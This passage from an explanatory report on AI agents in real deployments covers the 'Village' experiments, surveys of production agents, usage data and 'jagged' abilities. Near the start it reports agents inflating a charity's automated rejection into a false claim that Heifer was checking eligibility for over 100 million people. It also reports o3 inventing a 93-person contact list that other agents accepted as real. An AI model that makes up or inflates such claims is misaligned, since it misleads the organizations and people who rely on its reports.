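One false claim grew in this way during a project to reduce poverty. The agents had built a website that helped people check which benefits they could get. The charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the website was useful and saved a note to cite the reply in future messages. By the end, they were telling other organizations that Heifer was using the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

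The saved note was a lasting change that made later work worse, a risk Du also describes. Agents often catch such errors within a session by comparing what they see with their action logs. But after several summaries, an agent in a later session is likely to accept the claim as fact. Agents can now search the Village's history, but Kozobarich found that they keep extensive records without going back to them. Luna had the same problem with its attendance policy, and on PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 often ignored helpful tools it had already found. Together, these cases are stronger evidence of the failure than any one of them alone because they come from such different settings.

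It may be less common in the newest agents. GPT-6 Astra can search its earlier contexts in the Codex harness, but neither the Village reports nor the story about Luna covers that model.

Encouraging agents to continue has had mixed results. In the Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after a series of technical problems, and repeated automatic reminders got it working again. On PlanBench-XL, however, telling agents to keep exploring did little. Reminders may get an agent working again without helping it find the right route, and the Village did not measure how much the resumed work achieved.

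Groups of agents beat single agents by a few points on BrowseComp, but Tekofsky reports that a single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals typically did about as well as the whole group. One reason may be that BrowseComp's answers are easy to check, whereas a mistake in the Village can spread among the agents. For example, OpenAI's o3 once invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents treated it as real for more than eight hours.

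### How companies use agents

A company can give an agent less freedom than Luna has. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main analysis covers the 86 surveyed systems that had reached a pilot or full production. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so the results predate all models released in 2026.

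Pan and colleagues got answers for 60 systems. Of these, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. They found participants partly through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample of this size, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The interviews show why the runs were short. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the main sequence of steps in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and that agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes could do little harm.

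Developers chose these designs mainly to make their systems reliable, which they found the hardest problem. But a ten-step limit does not measure how far the agent could have gone, and an agent that must follow a fixed plan has little chance to show whether it can make a new one. The survey's results could therefore mean that agents are weak when plans change, but they could equally mean that companies are just cautious. That caution is reasonable, since even GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts on only about half of ShellBench's everyday tasks.

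Some teams specified exactly which documents the agent should search at each step. This can protect private data and make results easier to check, so their choice doesn't prove that the agent would search badly on its own.

The interviews also showed that companies often change the model while keeping the same tools and instructions, a case the tool experiments left out. Prompts and tests can become so closely fitted to one model's behavior that a better model breaks the workflow, which is why some teams kept old models running.

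In line with the self-revision experiments, developers reported that programming agents can compile their code and run tests, but most other agents get no quick signal that they have made a mistake. The insurance team might learn of an error only when a patient's approval was delayed. People checked the results in 74% of the 31 systems with data on evaluation.

### Which jobs and which models

Usage figures show where people find agents worth using, which is different from where agents can work. Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) summarizes Merlin Stein's study of 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between late 2024 and early 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of them. This suggests much less breadth than the survey by Pan and colleagues, which covered systems in 26 fields.

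Neither figure measures an agent's breadth. Stein counted tools, and developers write many tools for their own work. Pan and colleagues sought out a variety of systems, but most of those they describe had one narrow job. Twenty-six fields can each have a useful agent even if no single agent could work in more than a few of them.

People also tend to give agents the kinds of tasks that went well before. If an agent writes good code but bad contracts, its users will soon send it mostly code, and its success rate will rise without any change in its ability. An agent can therefore have a high success rate in actual use and still score low on a benchmark that samples many professions.

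Agents in use are often older than those at the top of the leaderboards. Willison reproduces billing data from Ramp, which provides credit cards to some 70,000 businesses. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of those customers' spending on Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 (the model behind Luna) for 8.3%, and Fable 5 for 8.0%. Opus 5 accounted for only 3.5%, mostly because it came out on 24 July. A complaint about "current agents" that summer could easily have been about a model several releases old.

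### "Jagged" abilities in developers' reports

People often call uneven abilities like these "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, popularized the word. In the study, using GPT-4 improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them less accurate on one that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities. The study was about people using a chatbot, not agents working alone. By November 2026, Mollick was also applying the word to Fable 5.2.

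Some reports contradict the claimed profile. A February newsletter from the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) described how an Anthropic researcher had 16 agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. The agents wrote all 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of about $20,000. The project required many dependent steps and a lot of correction, both supposed weaknesses of agents. But programmers can test a compiler by running it on existing programs and checking the results, so this success agrees with the finding that agents revise well when they can check their work. The result also came from an employee of the company that made the model, and a failed attempt might never have become public.

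The same newsletter reports that Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known software developer, had gone from AI skeptic to relying on agents. He advised people to stop trying to do meaningful work through a chatbot. His change of mind deserves some weight because he is an experienced developer who had been critical, but it concerns his own kind of work and doesn't show which of the agents' abilities had improved.

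Developers disagree about how much a model upgrade helps. According to a passage on Willison's blog, improving a coding harness seemed hardly worth the effort before Fable because each new model would "paper over most of your problems". Some teams in the 2025 interviews experienced the opposite. A programmer who directs an agent personally can adjust to a new model within minutes, but a company with a fixed workflow may have to test every step again.

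Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. The shops and the Village are among the few attempts to measure that gap. Their agents faced vague goals, unreliable people and faulty information at the same time. To find out which of these problems hurts performance most, someone would have to run the same agent in several similar shops, change one condition at a time, and give a human manager the same job.
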